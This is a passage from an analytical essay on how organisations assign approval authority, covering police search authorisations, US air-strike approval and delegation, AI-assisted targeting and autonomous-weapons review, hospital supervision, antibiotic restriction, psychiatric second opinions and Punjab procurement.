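HMICFRS and two other police bodies later reviewed 27 authorisations from four forces and found that all of them referred to relevant intelligence and none covered an unnecessarily large area. They were more worried about training, which forces didn't always give to newly promoted or temporary inspectors. One assistant chief constable, who preferred to keep the decision at chief-officer level, told Smith and colleagues that competence and training should count as well as rank.

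None of this evidence shows what share of harmful authorisations approvers catch. An authorisation is harmful if its searches do more damage, including to people's trust in the police, than the violence they prevent would have done. HMICFRS concluded that forces don't always know whether their use of the power has done more harm than good, and the published figures leave out requests that approvers refused.

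Some officers argued that an authorisation should count as a success if the violence it was meant to prevent doesn't happen. But if "may" means a 20–60% chance of violence, there would be no violence in 40–80% of cases even if the searches achieved nothing. By that measure, a careless approver would usually look successful, especially when the case for a search was weak.

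## Who may approve an air strike

American forces set the rank needed to approve each planned air strike according to how much harm the strike is likely to do to civilians, whereas police forces' changes to the rank needed for Section 60 searches applied to every authorisation. Much of the public evidence on how the American system works comes from the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, where the military moved approval authority to lower ranks in 2015–16 and again in December 2016.

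### How estimated harm determines the rank

Suppose a commander wants to bomb a machine gun on the roof of a house. Staff first make a collateral damage estimate, a calculation of the likely harm to civilians and protected buildings, using a method with five levels. They work out how far the blast and fragments would reach and check what lies within that distance. If other homes are there, the estimate moves up a level, and the staff look for a smaller bomb, a different fuse or a better angle that would spare those homes. At the highest level, they estimate how many civilians the strike would kill even with these precautions.

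*The Biden Administration Faces a Reckoning Decades in the Making* (Waldman and Paradis, 2022) explains that higher levels eventually require approval from a higher-ranking commander. The exact criteria are secret. The process is meant to keep the risk of collateral damage below 10%, or below 1% for critical infrastructure.

Commanders have also used a "non-combatant value", the number of civilian deaths they will accept for a given kind of target. According to Military Times, this was as high as 26 for some targets in Iraq from 2007 and nine in Afghanistan in 2010. It could apply to an area as small as a city block for a few hours. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that having such a number at least forces the military to discuss how many deaths are acceptable.

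These thresholds reserve senior commanders' time for the strikes where a mistake would kill the most people, but they depend on an accurate estimate of the danger. Suppose 20 planned strikes would each kill a family, and staff notice the danger in ten of them. If senior commanders stop eight of those ten, 12 deadly strikes go ahead. Even if they stopped all ten, the other ten would go ahead, because strikes with a low estimate go to lower-ranking officers, who see no sign of danger either. The FBI's rule for sensitive searches had the same weakness, since it worked only when staff recognised that a search was sensitive.

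### Authority moves closer to the fighting

Until late 2015, nearly all strikes on Islamic State that put civilians at risk needed formal approval from the four-star general in charge of Central Command, the regional headquarters in Tampa, Florida. Over the next six months, the Pentagon gradually passed much of this authority to Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland, who commanded the campaign from the region. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement* reports that MacFarland's deputy could also decide. Lower-ranking officers could approve some strikes, while the riskiest still needed approval from Central Command or the White House.

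The military wanted faster decisions. A militant leader driving along an open road may be a target for only a few minutes, and a request to Tampa could take longer. Colonel Steve Warren, the campaign's spokesman, also told Military Times that headquarters might delegate approval for a type of target, such as oil trucks, after seeing many similar requests. This is a sensible way to decide what to delegate, as long as headquarters checks how the earlier strikes turned out.

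Warren said that the change "does not translate to more civilian casualties", and another spokesman said that the standards for avoiding them had not changed. But officials who spoke anonymously to Military Times described a second change over the same months. The military had accepted civilian deaths only in very limited cases, but would now accept up to ten in several areas. The analysis before each strike may have been as rigorous as before, but approvers were allowed to accept more deaths. A worse outcome could have come from the looser standard, the approvers' lower rank or both, as with the police, who moved from "will" to "may" when inspectors took over.

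In December 2016, during the battle for Mosul in Iraq, the coalition let more battlefield commanders, and the advisers working alongside Iraqi units, call in strikes. A spokesman told Airwars, a group that monitors civilian deaths, that this would make the coalition more responsive to Iraqi troops. He called it "merely a procedural change", and the coalition maintained that strikes would face the same scrutiny as before.

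That is hard to reconcile with the earlier procedure. Another spokesman said the main change was that a "strike cell" in Baghdad no longer had to clear individual strikes. According to Human Rights Watch, the cell gave aircraft information about the target area, confirmed that the enemy was there and recommended how to attack. The change therefore removed a check by a second group of people with their own sources of information, as well as a more senior approval. If strikes became worse afterwards, losing that information might have mattered more than losing the senior approval.

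Brigadier General Rick Uribe, who approved strikes in many parts of Iraq, described the checks that remained to the Los Angeles Times in March 2017. Someone in the field had to see the target directly, or the strike cell had to confirm it from at least two kinds of intelligence. After a coalition commander approved the strike, Iraqi officials had to agree, and they sometimes refused. The controller directing the weapon could still cancel or divert it if, for example, an unknown person walked into view. The controller ranked far below the general but had the most recent information about the target, and Uribe said that controllers called off strikes "all the time".

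### Civilian deaths and the battle for Mosul

By mid-March 2017, Airwars estimated that the coalition had killed at least 2,590 civilians since 2014, while the coalition acknowledged 220. The coalition's figure is a poor test of whether delegation did harm, because by the end of January the coalition had assessed only 319 alleged incidents, 36% of those Airwars had recorded. Airwars' figures are more complete but include many weak allegations. Only about 47% of the incidents had either an admission from the coalition or two credible sources and a known strike nearby.

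The table shows the alleged incidents that Airwars recorded, with monthly averages.

| Period | Alleged incidents | Per month | Authority over riskier strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| August to December 2014 | 62 | about 13 | Central Command |
| 2015 | 261 | about 22 | Central Command, then increasingly the campaign's commander |
| 2016 | 454 | about 38 | Campaign's commander, deputy and some lower ranks |
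| January 1 to March 15, 2017 | 245 | about 100 | More battlefield commanders |

Heavier bombing explains part of the rise. The coalition dropped about 2,000 bombs a month in the first 20 months of the campaign and about 3,500 a month in January and February 2017. Dividing the incidents by the bombs gives roughly one alleged incident per 100 bombs up to the end of 2015 and three per 100 in early 2017. The incident and bomb counts don't cover exactly the same periods, but an increase that large suggests that something besides the amount of bombing had changed.

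Delegation is one possible cause, and the move into dense cities is another. A strike on a machine gun that might endanger nobody else in the desert could, in west Mosul, bring down a house with several families in the basement. More than 400,000 civilians were still trapped there in March 2017. Islamic State fired from rooftops and, according to the United Nations, locked families inside the buildings below. Iraqi units set up positions in residential streets and needed air support at short notice, which was also the reason for the delegation. The move into cities would therefore have increased the number of dangerous strikes at about the time of the delegation, whatever the approval rule.

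Another reason for doubt is that Human Rights Watch describes the December change as applying to procedures in Iraq, yet about 99 of the 245 incidents in early 2017 were around Raqqa, in Syria. The rise there could have come from heavier bombing, looser rules that covered both countries, or separate delegations of authority to American special forces. The campaign's commander acknowledged "minor adjustments" to the written rules for using force but kept them secret.

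Isolating the effect of delegation would require comparing strikes that the Baghdad cell cleared with similar strikes that it didn't, in the same districts and weeks. The military had video of many of the strikes and could have attempted this comparison, but it does not appear to have published one.

In Afghanistan, by contrast, commanders restricted what anyone could approve, with successive orders limiting the use of air-delivered weapons in populated areas. According to *Minimizing civilian harm in populated areas* (2017), the United Nations attributed 629 civilian deaths in 2007 and 162 in 2014 to the Afghan government and its allies. But foreign forces were also leaving by 2014, so some of the fall is because they did less fighting.

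### The strike on al-Jadidah

On March 17, 2017, an American air strike hit a house in Mosul's al-Jadidah district. A man who had been staying there said about 140 people had taken shelter in the house, and he told Human Rights Watch that he and rescue workers pulled at least 100 bodies from the rubble. The American military's investigation, published that May, found that an aircraft had dropped a 500-pound bomb on two snipers on the roof. The military counted at least 105 civilian deaths and concluded that explosives placed in the house by Islamic State had caused the collapse. The man had seen no sign of explosives when he left two days before the strike, but an Iraqi commander who inspected the site also thought the explosion had come from inside.

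The investigation found that the officer who approved the strike didn't know there were civilians in the building. If that is right, the system for matching rank to harm couldn't have sent this decision to the right person, because a strike on two snipers with one fairly small bomb looked minor. A more senior commander with the same information would probably have approved it too. Another reviewer could have helped by asking when anyone had last watched people going in or out of the building, and by refusing to proceed without an answer.

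General Stephen Townsend, who then led the campaign, said the changes to the written rules had played no part in the strike. His statement doesn't settle whether the December procedure played a part, because the coalition treated its approval procedure as separate from its rules for using force.

### Calling a strike self-defence

American forces can approve a strike in three ways. A deliberate strike goes through the whole targeting process and normally takes at least 24 hours to prepare. A dynamic strike, against a target that appears unexpectedly, goes through a shorter version. A self-defence strike, which troops can call in when they face a hostile act or clear hostile intent, can skip the process. An officer on the ground can order it without going through the commanders who would normally decide.

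Waldman and Paradis examine two disastrous strikes that used this route, both reported by *The New York Times*. In 2017, American special forces had a bomber drop three 2,000-pound bombs on the Tabqa Dam in Syria. The dam was on a no-strike list, and analysts had advised using only low-yield weapons near it. The damage was so severe that the warring sides stopped fighting to let engineers prevent a flood that could have killed tens of thousands. Staff at the air operations centre in Qatar, which was supposed to direct the air war, didn't know about the strike beforehand.

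The other strike took place at Baghuz, Islamic State's last stronghold in Syria. Syrian partner forces said that they were under attack and that no civilians were in the area, so an American ground commander had a jet drop three 500-pound bombs. Staff in Qatar, who were watching drone video of a crowd that included women and children, at first didn't know who was bombing it. According to Waldman and Paradis, the strike killed more than 60 women and children. A later military review under General Michael Garrett counted 52 fighters and four civilians killed, and found that the ground commander had believed no civilians were present.

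Both cases are good evidence for the value of central review, but little evidence that the reviewer's rank matters. In each case, somebody higher in the organisation had information that could have prevented the strike, but it didn't reach the person deciding because the strike went through the self-defence route. A fairly junior officer in Qatar with the list and the video might have been able to prevent both strikes.

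One Air Force officer told *The New York Times* that self-defence strikes made up about 80% of American sorties by late 2018. Troops may have been using the self-defence route to avoid approval, and heavy use of emergency software changes raises a similar suspicion. Alternatively, most of the remaining work may have been support for ground troops under fire. But in both disastrous strikes partner forces made the request, and the targeting manual had historically treated threats to allies as a reason for a dynamic strike, which keeps some of the checks.

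A RAND Corporation study for Congress found that dynamic and self-defence strikes often went ahead without a damage estimate. The team that tracked civilian deaths also received much less video of self-defence strikes than of planned ones. The strikes with the fewest prior checks therefore also left the least evidence for later review. A 2021 inspection concluded that Central Command had followed its strike procedures, but this is limited reassurance because those procedures allow troops to skip the damage estimate.

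Emergencies don't always require bypassing central command. In 2018, some 500 fighters, including Russian mercenaries, attacked about 40 American troops in eastern Syria. The Americans called in air strikes that killed 200 to 300 of the attackers, and none of the Americans died. The orders appear to have gone through the air operations centre in Qatar.

Waldman and Paradis recommend an automatic, independent audit of every strike that skips the normal process, and the more steps a strike skipped, the stricter the audit would be. An officer with a good reason could still act at once, but would expect to explain the decision later. They cite a 2006 ruling by Israel's Supreme Court that requires an independent investigation after each targeted killing, though they don't show that the ruling reduced civilian deaths. An audit needs video and reliable reports from the ground, both of which were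 scarce for self-defence strikes.

### What the approvers believed in Kabul

On August 29, 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed nearly 200 people outside Kabul airport, American forces fired a missile at a white Toyota in the city, believing it carried another bomb. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation. The strike killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

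Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike for the Pentagon. Intelligence had warned of an attack using a white Toyota Corolla. When a similar car stopped at a building that analysts associated with Islamic State, the team followed it for about eight hours. People in the car picked up and dropped off passengers and loaded containers that the team took for explosives. Said found that the team had shown confirmation bias, interpreting each ordinary event as support for what it already believed. He also found communication failures, but no violation of the law.

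Video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch. In Said's view, the child was easy to miss in real time, though a viewer who knew what to look for could spot the child. He recommended including someone whose job is to challenge the team's interpretation, sharing information better among those involved, and reviewing how teams check for civilians before a strike.

This team watched one car for most of a day, while the judges in Utah typically spent three minutes on a warrant, so haste alone can't explain the mistake. Watching longer gave the team more ambiguous events to misread, and nobody was responsible for looking for an innocent explanation. A more senior approver would probably have heard the same account of a bomber preparing an attack and had the same reason to fear waiting. Said's proposed challenger would need the video, the raw intelligence and enough standing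 to interrupt, but wouldn't need to outrank the person deciding.

### Twenty seconds for each target

Software can also give approvers a mistaken belief. In April 2024, the Israeli publications *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* reported that the Israeli military had used an AI system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza, citing interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One officer described his role as a "stamp of approval" and said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man.

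According to the same report, the officers knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. If so, about 100 of every 1,000 people it proposed were not militants. An officer who checked only whether the person was a man would catch the women among them but, however careful, would miss every man the system had mistaken for a militant, which was the most likely kind of error.

Lack of time is only part of the explanation. The officer described handling dozens of targets a day. Reviewing 50 targets takes about 17 minutes at 20 seconds each, and would take less than two hours even at two minutes each. But testing the system's conclusion would have required examining the underlying intelligence, which could take far longer than two minutes per target.

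The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target complies with international law and the military's own rules. The two accounts conflict less over whether a check was required than over how people carried it out. We can't tell from six anonymous officers how common 20-second approvals were across the army, or from a written requirement whether officers met it. Records of how long officers spent on each target and what they opened would help answer these questions, as would planting known errors among the targets to see whether officers caught them.

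Witnesses raised similar worries at a US congressional hearing in September 2026, arguing that human approval may not ensure control when AI recommends targets and leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### Senior review of autonomous weapons

The US Defense Department requires some of its most senior officials to approve weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. The rule is in the department's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Like a company's decision to release an AI model, one approval covers many later actions that the approvers will never see.

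A weapon covered by the rule needs senior approval twice, in addition to the ordinary weapons review (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the under secretary for research and engineering must approve it before formal development. The first two must approve it again before the military fields it, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for "urgent military need", so this system also has an emergency bypass, though a very senior official controls it.

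Because the three officials have different responsibilities, they are more likely to notice different problems than three people from one office. A working group collects the information for them. When the department introduced the group, an official told Breaking Defense (2023) that the senior reviewers would still make the decision. Their judgement will depend heavily on what the group gives them, as the FBI's leaders depended on what agents put in the Carter Page applications.

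The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive or which weapons have been through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Without the numbers of proposals, refusals and later failures, outsiders can't estimate what share of dangerous designs the review catches, or tell whether developers abandon such designs before submitting them.

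The review also leaves out software that recommends targets for an officer to approve. The weapon may not count as autonomous, even if the officer approves nearly everything. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that treating the whole chain from finding a target to attacking it as a weapon system would require a new definition. Under the present definition, software that proposes thousands of targets to people may need none of the three senior signatures that a missile choosing its own target can require.

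The rules were unsettled in late 2026. The directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase with no clear definition. Human Rights Watch, in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), interprets a January Pentagon memo as having dropped that requirement. But the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), published in its July/August issue, still describes the requirement as part of the directive.

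On June 5, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Senator Ruben Gallego warned that a hurried revision could weaken the safeguards and lead to accidents involving civilians or friendly troops.

The Senate's armed services committee has proposed writing the existing review into law in the annual defence bill for 2027. Its draft would require weapons to record how they select targets and to let operators intervene. It would also create a database of failures and near misses, which could eventually show whether weapons that passed the senior review performed as the reviewers expected. But the Pentagon office that would test the weapons faces a proposed two-thirds budget cut. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense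 Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards in the bill.

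## Senior doctors, restricted drugs and second opinions

Hospitals, like armies, reserve dangerous decisions for particular people, but hospitals have studied the results much more openly. Researchers have randomly varied how closely senior doctors supervise junior ones and compared several ways of controlling powerful antibiotics. In England, a regulator publishes yearly figures on the psychiatrists who must approve other doctors' treatment of some patients.

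### Training grades and privileges

Before a doctor starts work, the hospital checks their licence, training and record, a process called credentialing. It then grants privileges, which list the treatments and procedures the doctor may carry out there without supervision. Even a senior surgeon might have privileges to remove gallbladders but not to operate on hearts. Privileges resemble a rule that only engineers who have passed a test in restoring databases may approve a deletion.

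Doctors in training depend more on other people's consent. In the United States, a resident is a qualified doctor training in a specialty, an intern is a first-year resident, and an attending physician is a senior doctor who supervises them. Under national guidelines, residents start with direct supervision and gradually move to indirect supervision, according to *Micromanagement During Clinical Supervision*. The right amount of supervision is a matter of opinion, and residents tend to want less than their attendings want to give.

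Hospitals also sort drugs into approval tiers. *Effect of Financially Punished Audit and Feedback in a Pediatric Setting* describes three tiers of antibiotics at a children's medical centre in China. Any doctor could prescribe ordinary antibiotics, senior doctors could also prescribe a second group, and nobody could prescribe a third group without an expert committee's approval. Children's Minnesota's *Implementation of protected antimicrobials* (2022) bases approval on specialty rather than seniority. Authorised practitioners, such as infectious disease and lung specialists, can order protected drugs, and other doctors generally need approval from one of them.

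### Senior doctors on the ward round

In a nine-month trial at Massachusetts General Hospital, published in 2018, 22 attendings each worked under two arrangements in random order. Under standard supervision, they saw new patients with the residents but discussed existing patients later in the day. Under increased supervision, they stayed for the whole morning round, including the visits to existing patients, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Effect of increased inpatient attending physician supervision on medical errors* (2019). Because every attending worked under both arrangements, the comparison doesn't depend on which of them were better doctors.

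The trial covered 1,259 patients and 5,772 patient-days (a patient-day is one day in hospital for one patient). The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

| | Attending available but not on the round | Attending on the round |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 1,000 patient-days | 107.6 (85.8–133.7) | 91.1 (76.9–104.0) |
| Minutes that interns spoke during rounds | 64 | 55 |
| Interns who felt autonomous | 91% | 72% |
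| More senior residents who felt autonomous | 97% | 58% |
| Interns who felt efficient | 73% | 55% |

The error rate was 15% lower with the attending present, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.21). If the extra supervision had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about a fifth of the time.

If we treat the two error rates as independent, the results are compatible with anything from about 35% fewer errors under supervision to 11% more. The trial was too small to distinguish a useful reduction from no effect. It would have needed roughly five times as much data to have an 80% chance of detecting a true reduction of 15%.

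On a ward with 20 patients, a 15% reduction in errors would prevent about one error every three days. Discussing existing patients took an average of 202 minutes a round under both arrangements, so an attending might spend up to ten hours on rounds for each error prevented. That would be a good use of time if many of the errors led to serious harm, but not if nearly all of them were trivial.

The attendings rated the quality of care more highly when they joined the rounds. They may have been right, or they may have overrated their own contribution. The effect of residents' lost autonomy is also hard to assess. Residents learn partly by making decisions, so a hospital that supervises them too closely could have less capable senior doctors in ten years, which a nine-month trial can't measure.

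The trial tested only the effect of additional senior supervision. Attendings saw new patients under both arrangements, so a senior doctor had already had a chance to correct the initial plan. The results therefore don't show that residents could safely admit patients alone.

Some observational evidence suggests that letting junior doctors work alone for a short time is safe, but that a long time may not be. *Association between independent practice time and patient outcomes in the emergency department* examined how long residents in three Taiwanese hospitals worked before a senior doctor stepped in. Patients whose residents worked alone for 30 to 120 minutes were no more likely to return within three days than those whose residents worked alone for less than 30 minutes. Return visits were more common when residents worked alone for more than two hours. However, long waits for a senior doctor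 may also be more common when a department is overcrowded, and overcrowding could itself worsen care.

Supervision doesn't necessarily bring a junior doctor's work up to a senior's standard either. *Primary anesthesia provider characteristics and risk factors for intraoperative medication errors* found markedly more drug errors in operations where a supervised trainee gave the anaesthetic than in those where a senior anaesthetist did. Part of the gap could come from reporting, since with a supervisor there is a second person who may notice and report a mistake. But supervisors can also miss errors they wouldn't have made themselves, especially when the error takes only a second and the trainee doesn't have to ask permission first.

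### Antibiotics that need a specialist's approval

The more widely doctors use an antibiotic, the more chance bacteria have to become resistant to it. A doctor treating a feverish patient has good reason to choose the most powerful drug available, because it benefits that patient and most of the harm falls on future ones. Hospitals therefore restrict drugs such as meropenem, which works against many bacteria that resist other antibiotics. The specialist who approves its use knows more about infections than most prescribers and also acts on behalf of future patients.

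Under prior approval, the doctor has to persuade a specialist before the patient receives the drug. The main alternative is audit and feedback, in which the doctor prescribes freely and a specialist or pharmacist reviews the patient's record afterwards, often two or three days later, and recommends any changes.

Cochrane's *Improving how physicians working in hospital settings prescribe antibiotics*, a 2017 review of 221 studies, found that both restriction and advice improve prescribing, and that restriction works better when combined with advice. In 29 randomised trials, programmes to improve prescribing raised the share of patients treated according to policy from 43% to 58%. In other trials, such programmes shortened treatment by about two days from an average of 11.

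In 28 randomised trials with 15,827 patients, 11% died both with and without a programme. This is reassuring about using fewer antibiotics, but probably less so about requiring prior approval, because the trials of prescribing mostly tested advice. Seven studies raised concerns that restriction delayed treatment and damaged trust between specialists and other doctors. Cochrane rated that evidence as low-certainty and called for more research.

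Restriction seems to have its greatest advantage over persuasion early on. SUPPORT Summaries' *What is the effectiveness of interventions to improve antibiotic prescribing practices* (2016) describes the previous edition of the Cochrane review, which compared restriction with persuasion, such as education and feedback. After one month, restriction had improved prescribing by 32 percentage points more than persuasion, though the true figure could be anywhere from 2 to 61. At 6, 12 and 24 months there was little or no difference. This pattern makes sense because a rule takes effect immediately, while advice needs time to change habits. But the review compared studies of restriction with separate studies of persuasion, and the hospitals may have differed in other ways.

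### Approving the first dose or reviewing the third day

Anderson, Watson and colleagues (2019), in *Feasibility of Core Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions in Community Hospitals*, planned to compare prior approval with later review of prescriptions in four North Carolina hospitals. All four rejected strict prior approval, mostly because their leaders believed that doctors would object. The researchers instead used a weaker version, in which a pharmacist reviewed the prescription after the first dose. Each hospital used this version for six months and a review at about 72 hours for another six, and the order varied between hospitals.

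The pharmacists judged 20% of prescriptions inappropriate at the early review and 41% at the later one. Laboratory results showing which bacteria were present were available for 28% of early reviews and 53% of later ones, so the difference doesn't mean that the early reviewers missed half the mistakes. A powerful drug can be a sensible choice while the cause of a fever is unknown, then become unnecessary once the laboratory finds bacteria that a milder drug would kill. An approver who decides only at the start can't catch prescriptions that become inappropriate later.

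Antibiotic use fell by about 4% with later review and did not fall with early review, both compared with the same months a year earlier. The study was too small to show much about individual drugs, and pharmacists reached only 31% of the patients who qualified for review under either method. Nobody checked the pharmacists' judgements of what was inappropriate.

In a survey, 31% of the doctors who responded also said they had chosen a different antibiotic at least once to avoid dealing with the pharmacist. The share was 26% after the period of early review and 38% after the period of later review, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Avoidance is therefore not limited to prior approval, and a fall in the use of a restricted drug may partly reflect doctors switching to other drugs.

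A trial at a large teaching hospital, which Anderson and colleagues also describe, tested true prior approval. Two medical teams needed approval before prescribing antibiotics, while two others received feedback after prescribing. The teams swapped after four months. The table shows the share of patients on antibiotics whose treatment broke the hospital's guidelines.

| Method | Day 1 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|
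| Prior approval | 34% | 41% |
| Later review with feedback | 57% | 36% |

Prior approval did much better than feedback on the first day, but its advantage had gone by the third. The first day's choice may matter most for a patient with a life-threatening infection. If the aim is to slow resistance, the total number of days on antibiotics matters too, and the typical patient spent longer on them under prior approval. The people who judged the treatment were trained in infectious diseases, like the specialists who run such programmes, so the results partly measure how far prescribers came to agree with specialists.

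Evidence from another teaching hospital, by contrast, supports prior approval. Mehta, Haynes and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Prior Authorization and Prospective Audit with Feedback for Antimicrobial Stewardship*, followed 55,336 patients for two years before and two years after the hospital stopped requiring prior approval. Antibiotic use had been falling every month, and after the change it rose at about the same pace. Patients also stayed in hospital longer. But the hospital lifted restrictions on many drugs and introduced audits for only three, so most of the drugs it released had neither check. The study is therefore better evidence that removing approval is risky than that feedback is a poor substitute for it. It also had no comparison hospital, so we can't rule out that patients became sicker or that outside pressures changed.

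None of these comparisons shows which method saves more lives. In South Korea, where programmes had relied on prior approval, two hospitals introduced audit and feedback for patients on dialysis and similar treatment. *Prospective Audit and Feedback for Antimicrobial Treatment of Patients* reports that their death rate was 30% lower afterwards. Reviewers had intervened on only 2.2% of 27,906 prescriptions. Even allowing for patients who had many prescriptions, it's hard to believe that so few interventions prevented 30% of deaths. Other improvements in care probably contributed.

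Hospitals have still moved towards later review. *Strategies, personnel, and diversity of pediatric antimicrobial stewardship programs* reports that 5% of the American children's hospitals it covered relied mainly on prior approval, 53% on audit and feedback, and 42% on a mixture. *Antimicrobial stewardship programs in a network of Canadian acute care hospitals* reports that about 90% of hospitals with a programme used audit and feedback, and 37% required prior approval for some drugs. Staffing may have influenced these choices as much as results did, because prior approval requires someone to be available overnight.

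### Letting urgent treatment start

Waiting for approval is most dangerous when a patient with a severe infection needs an antibiotic at once. Hospitals deal with this by letting doctors skip approval for a limited time. Vanderbilt University Medical Center exempts meropenem from approval for the first 72 hours in intensive care. Children's Minnesota lets any practitioner order it for 48 hours if the patient has a documented history of certain resistant bacteria. The Chinese children's centre released restricted drugs without approval between midnight and 8 a.m. and reviewed them in the morning.

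These exemptions could encourage doctors to wait until the approver has gone home. When one American hospital relaxed overnight approval for two drugs, it found no sign of this and no immediate jump in overnight orders, although orders rose gradually. Allowing the first dose before approval can also shift the delay to the second dose. *Evaluation of a hybrid antimicrobial restriction process*, a study of a hospital that allows provisional doses, therefore counted how often the next dose was at least 90 minutes late.

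Another option is to make the prescriber give a reason and to send only unusual cases to a specialist. *Indication-based electronic prescribing intervention reduces unnecessary meropenem use in a safety-net hospital* describes a system that asked doctors to select an accepted reason when they ordered meropenem. Use of the drug fell by 41%. In the first year, 79% of 500 orders met the criteria, and only 18% of those relied on approval from the specialist team. Septic shock, a life-threatening reaction to infection, accounted for more than half.

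The fall in use was about twice as large as the share of orders that failed the criteria, possibly because doctors stopped placing orders they couldn't justify. The study compared one hospital before and after the change, so something else could also have reduced use. It also doesn't show how many patients had the condition the doctor selected. The FBI's drop-down menu of reasons hadn't stopped improper searches.

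### Second opinions on compulsory psychiatric treatment

In England, the Mental Health Act lets doctors treat some detained patients without their consent. Once a patient has been on medicine for three months, continuing it without consent generally requires approval from a second opinion appointed doctor. The same safeguard covers electroconvulsive therapy, which passes an electric current through the brain, and some patients on community treatment orders, who live outside hospital under conditions. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), the health and care regulator, appoints these doctors. They are senior (consultant) psychiatrists, but the doctor whose plan they review may be just as senior.

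A second-opinion doctor can approve the treatment plan in whole, in part or not at all. In 10,851 completed cases with a recorded outcome, they left 79% of plans unchanged, according to CQC's *Monitoring the Mental Health Act in 2024/25*. They changed 17% slightly and 3% significantly, and issued no certificate in 2%. (The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.)

These doctors intervened in about one case in five, mostly to make a small change, such as lowering a dose or striking out one drug, rather than to refuse outright. If we counted only refusals, they would look as lenient as the judges in Utah, who eventually approved 98% of search warrants. An approver who can only say yes or no must either block a mostly sound plan or accept its faults, whereas these doctors could correct the faults and approve the rest.

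CQC takes the changes as a sign of how important the safeguard is, but it doesn't report whether patients did better because of them. The changes may only reflect disagreement among psychiatrists about treatment. To test this, CQC could send a sample of plans to two doctors who don't see each other's decisions. If each changed a fifth of the plans and their choices were unrelated, both would change about 4% of the plans. The overlap would be much larger if both were responding to clear faults.

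Hospitals must also report later on the approved treatment, and a panel of clinicians reads the reports. Of 3,758 reports in 2024/25, about one in five needed some follow-up, for example to confirm that patients on high doses of antipsychotic drugs were having the extra physical checks they needed. If the panel has concerns, CQC can withdraw the approval and require a new second opinion. The follow-ups show that one approval did not settle every question, but they don't prove that the second-opinion doctor was wrong, since the patient's condition or care may have changed.

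In 2024/25, White British detained patients waited 16 days on average for an assessment, and Black or Black British detained patients waited 21. CQC does not yet know why these waits differ, and the doctors don't see a patient's ethnicity when they decide which cases to take. For patients on community treatment orders, the average wait was 94 days.

A slow antibiotic approval can leave a patient untreated, whereas patients waiting for a second opinion may already be receiving treatment that nobody independent has examined. Hospitals cancelled 27% of the 15,999 requests for second opinions, and the most common recorded reason was that the patient had already gone home. CQC points out that some of these patients may have spent their whole detention on treatment they did not or could not consent to, without ever getting the second opinion. Doctors can treat urgently in the meantime, but the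 law firm Mills & Reeve reports CQC's concern that patients and clinicians are left in "legal limbo" when the authority for urgent treatment runs out before the second opinion arrives.

The Mental Health Act 2025, which became law in December 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *Mental Health Act 2025*), will increase demand on the second-opinion service, though the government will probably phase in the changes over about ten years. CQC's *Monitoring the Mental Health Act in 2023/24* had already reported a shortage of doctors able to provide second opinions.

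### What the approver sees and knows

An attending on a ward round can see at the bedside that a patient looks worse than the chart suggests. Antibiotic reviewers mostly work from what others have written. In the North Carolina hospitals, pharmacists relied on the medical record alone for 58% of early reviews and 32% of later ones. Second-opinion doctors fall in between, because most of their consultations are now online.

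There is little evidence on how much this contact improves decisions. The share of second-opinion visits that take place in person has risen for three years running. The share of plans the doctors left unchanged also rose slightly, from 76% in CQC's *Monitoring the Mental Health Act in 2022/23* to 77% the next year and 79% in 2024/25. This is only weak evidence that meeting patients in person doesn't reveal many more faults, because the original plans may have improved over the same period. CQC could test this much better by choosing at random which patients the doctor visits in person.

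Approvers also differ in how much knowledge they add. A second-opinion psychiatrist has similar training to the doctor who wrote the plan and mainly adds independence. An infectious disease specialist knows things about resistant bacteria that a general doctor may not. In the teaching-hospital trial, prior approval cut first-day guideline departures from 57% to 34%. The trial therefore gives some support to choosing approvers for expertise the proposer lacks. It doesn't show that rank would have the same effect, because it didn't include senior doctors from other specialties as approvers.

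Standing may still matter when a reviewer can only advise. In *How does the antimicrobial stewardship provider role affect prospective audit and feedback*, Hammond, Kabbani and colleagues (2024) studied 731 recommendations on restricted antibiotics at a Canadian hospital. Prescribers fully accepted 82% of them, and were more likely to accept a recommendation from a physician than from another reviewer. The physicians may have given better advice, or prescribers may have found it harder to ignore a fellow doctor. If the second explanation is right, a pharmacist who gave equally good advice would prevent fewer mistakes.

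## Purchasing and lending: moving approval up or down

The government of Punjab, a Pakistani province of 110 million people, randomly chose which of its officials needed approval to spend money. This experiment gives unusually clean evidence on what happens when an organisation takes power away from an approver. The evidence from banks is less clean, but their files record what the proposer knew, what the approver decided and often whether the borrower repaid, which makes them useful for studying information distance.

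### How an auditor could hold up a box of pens

Each government office in Punjab has a procurement officer who buys what the staff need. If a teacher asks for pens, the officer usually collects three quotes and has to choose the cheapest. After the vendor delivers the pens, the officer sends the paperwork to the local branch of the Accountant General, an independent federal agency. If the auditor there accepts the documents, the vendor gets paid. If not, the auditor can ask for more documents, and the vendor waits.

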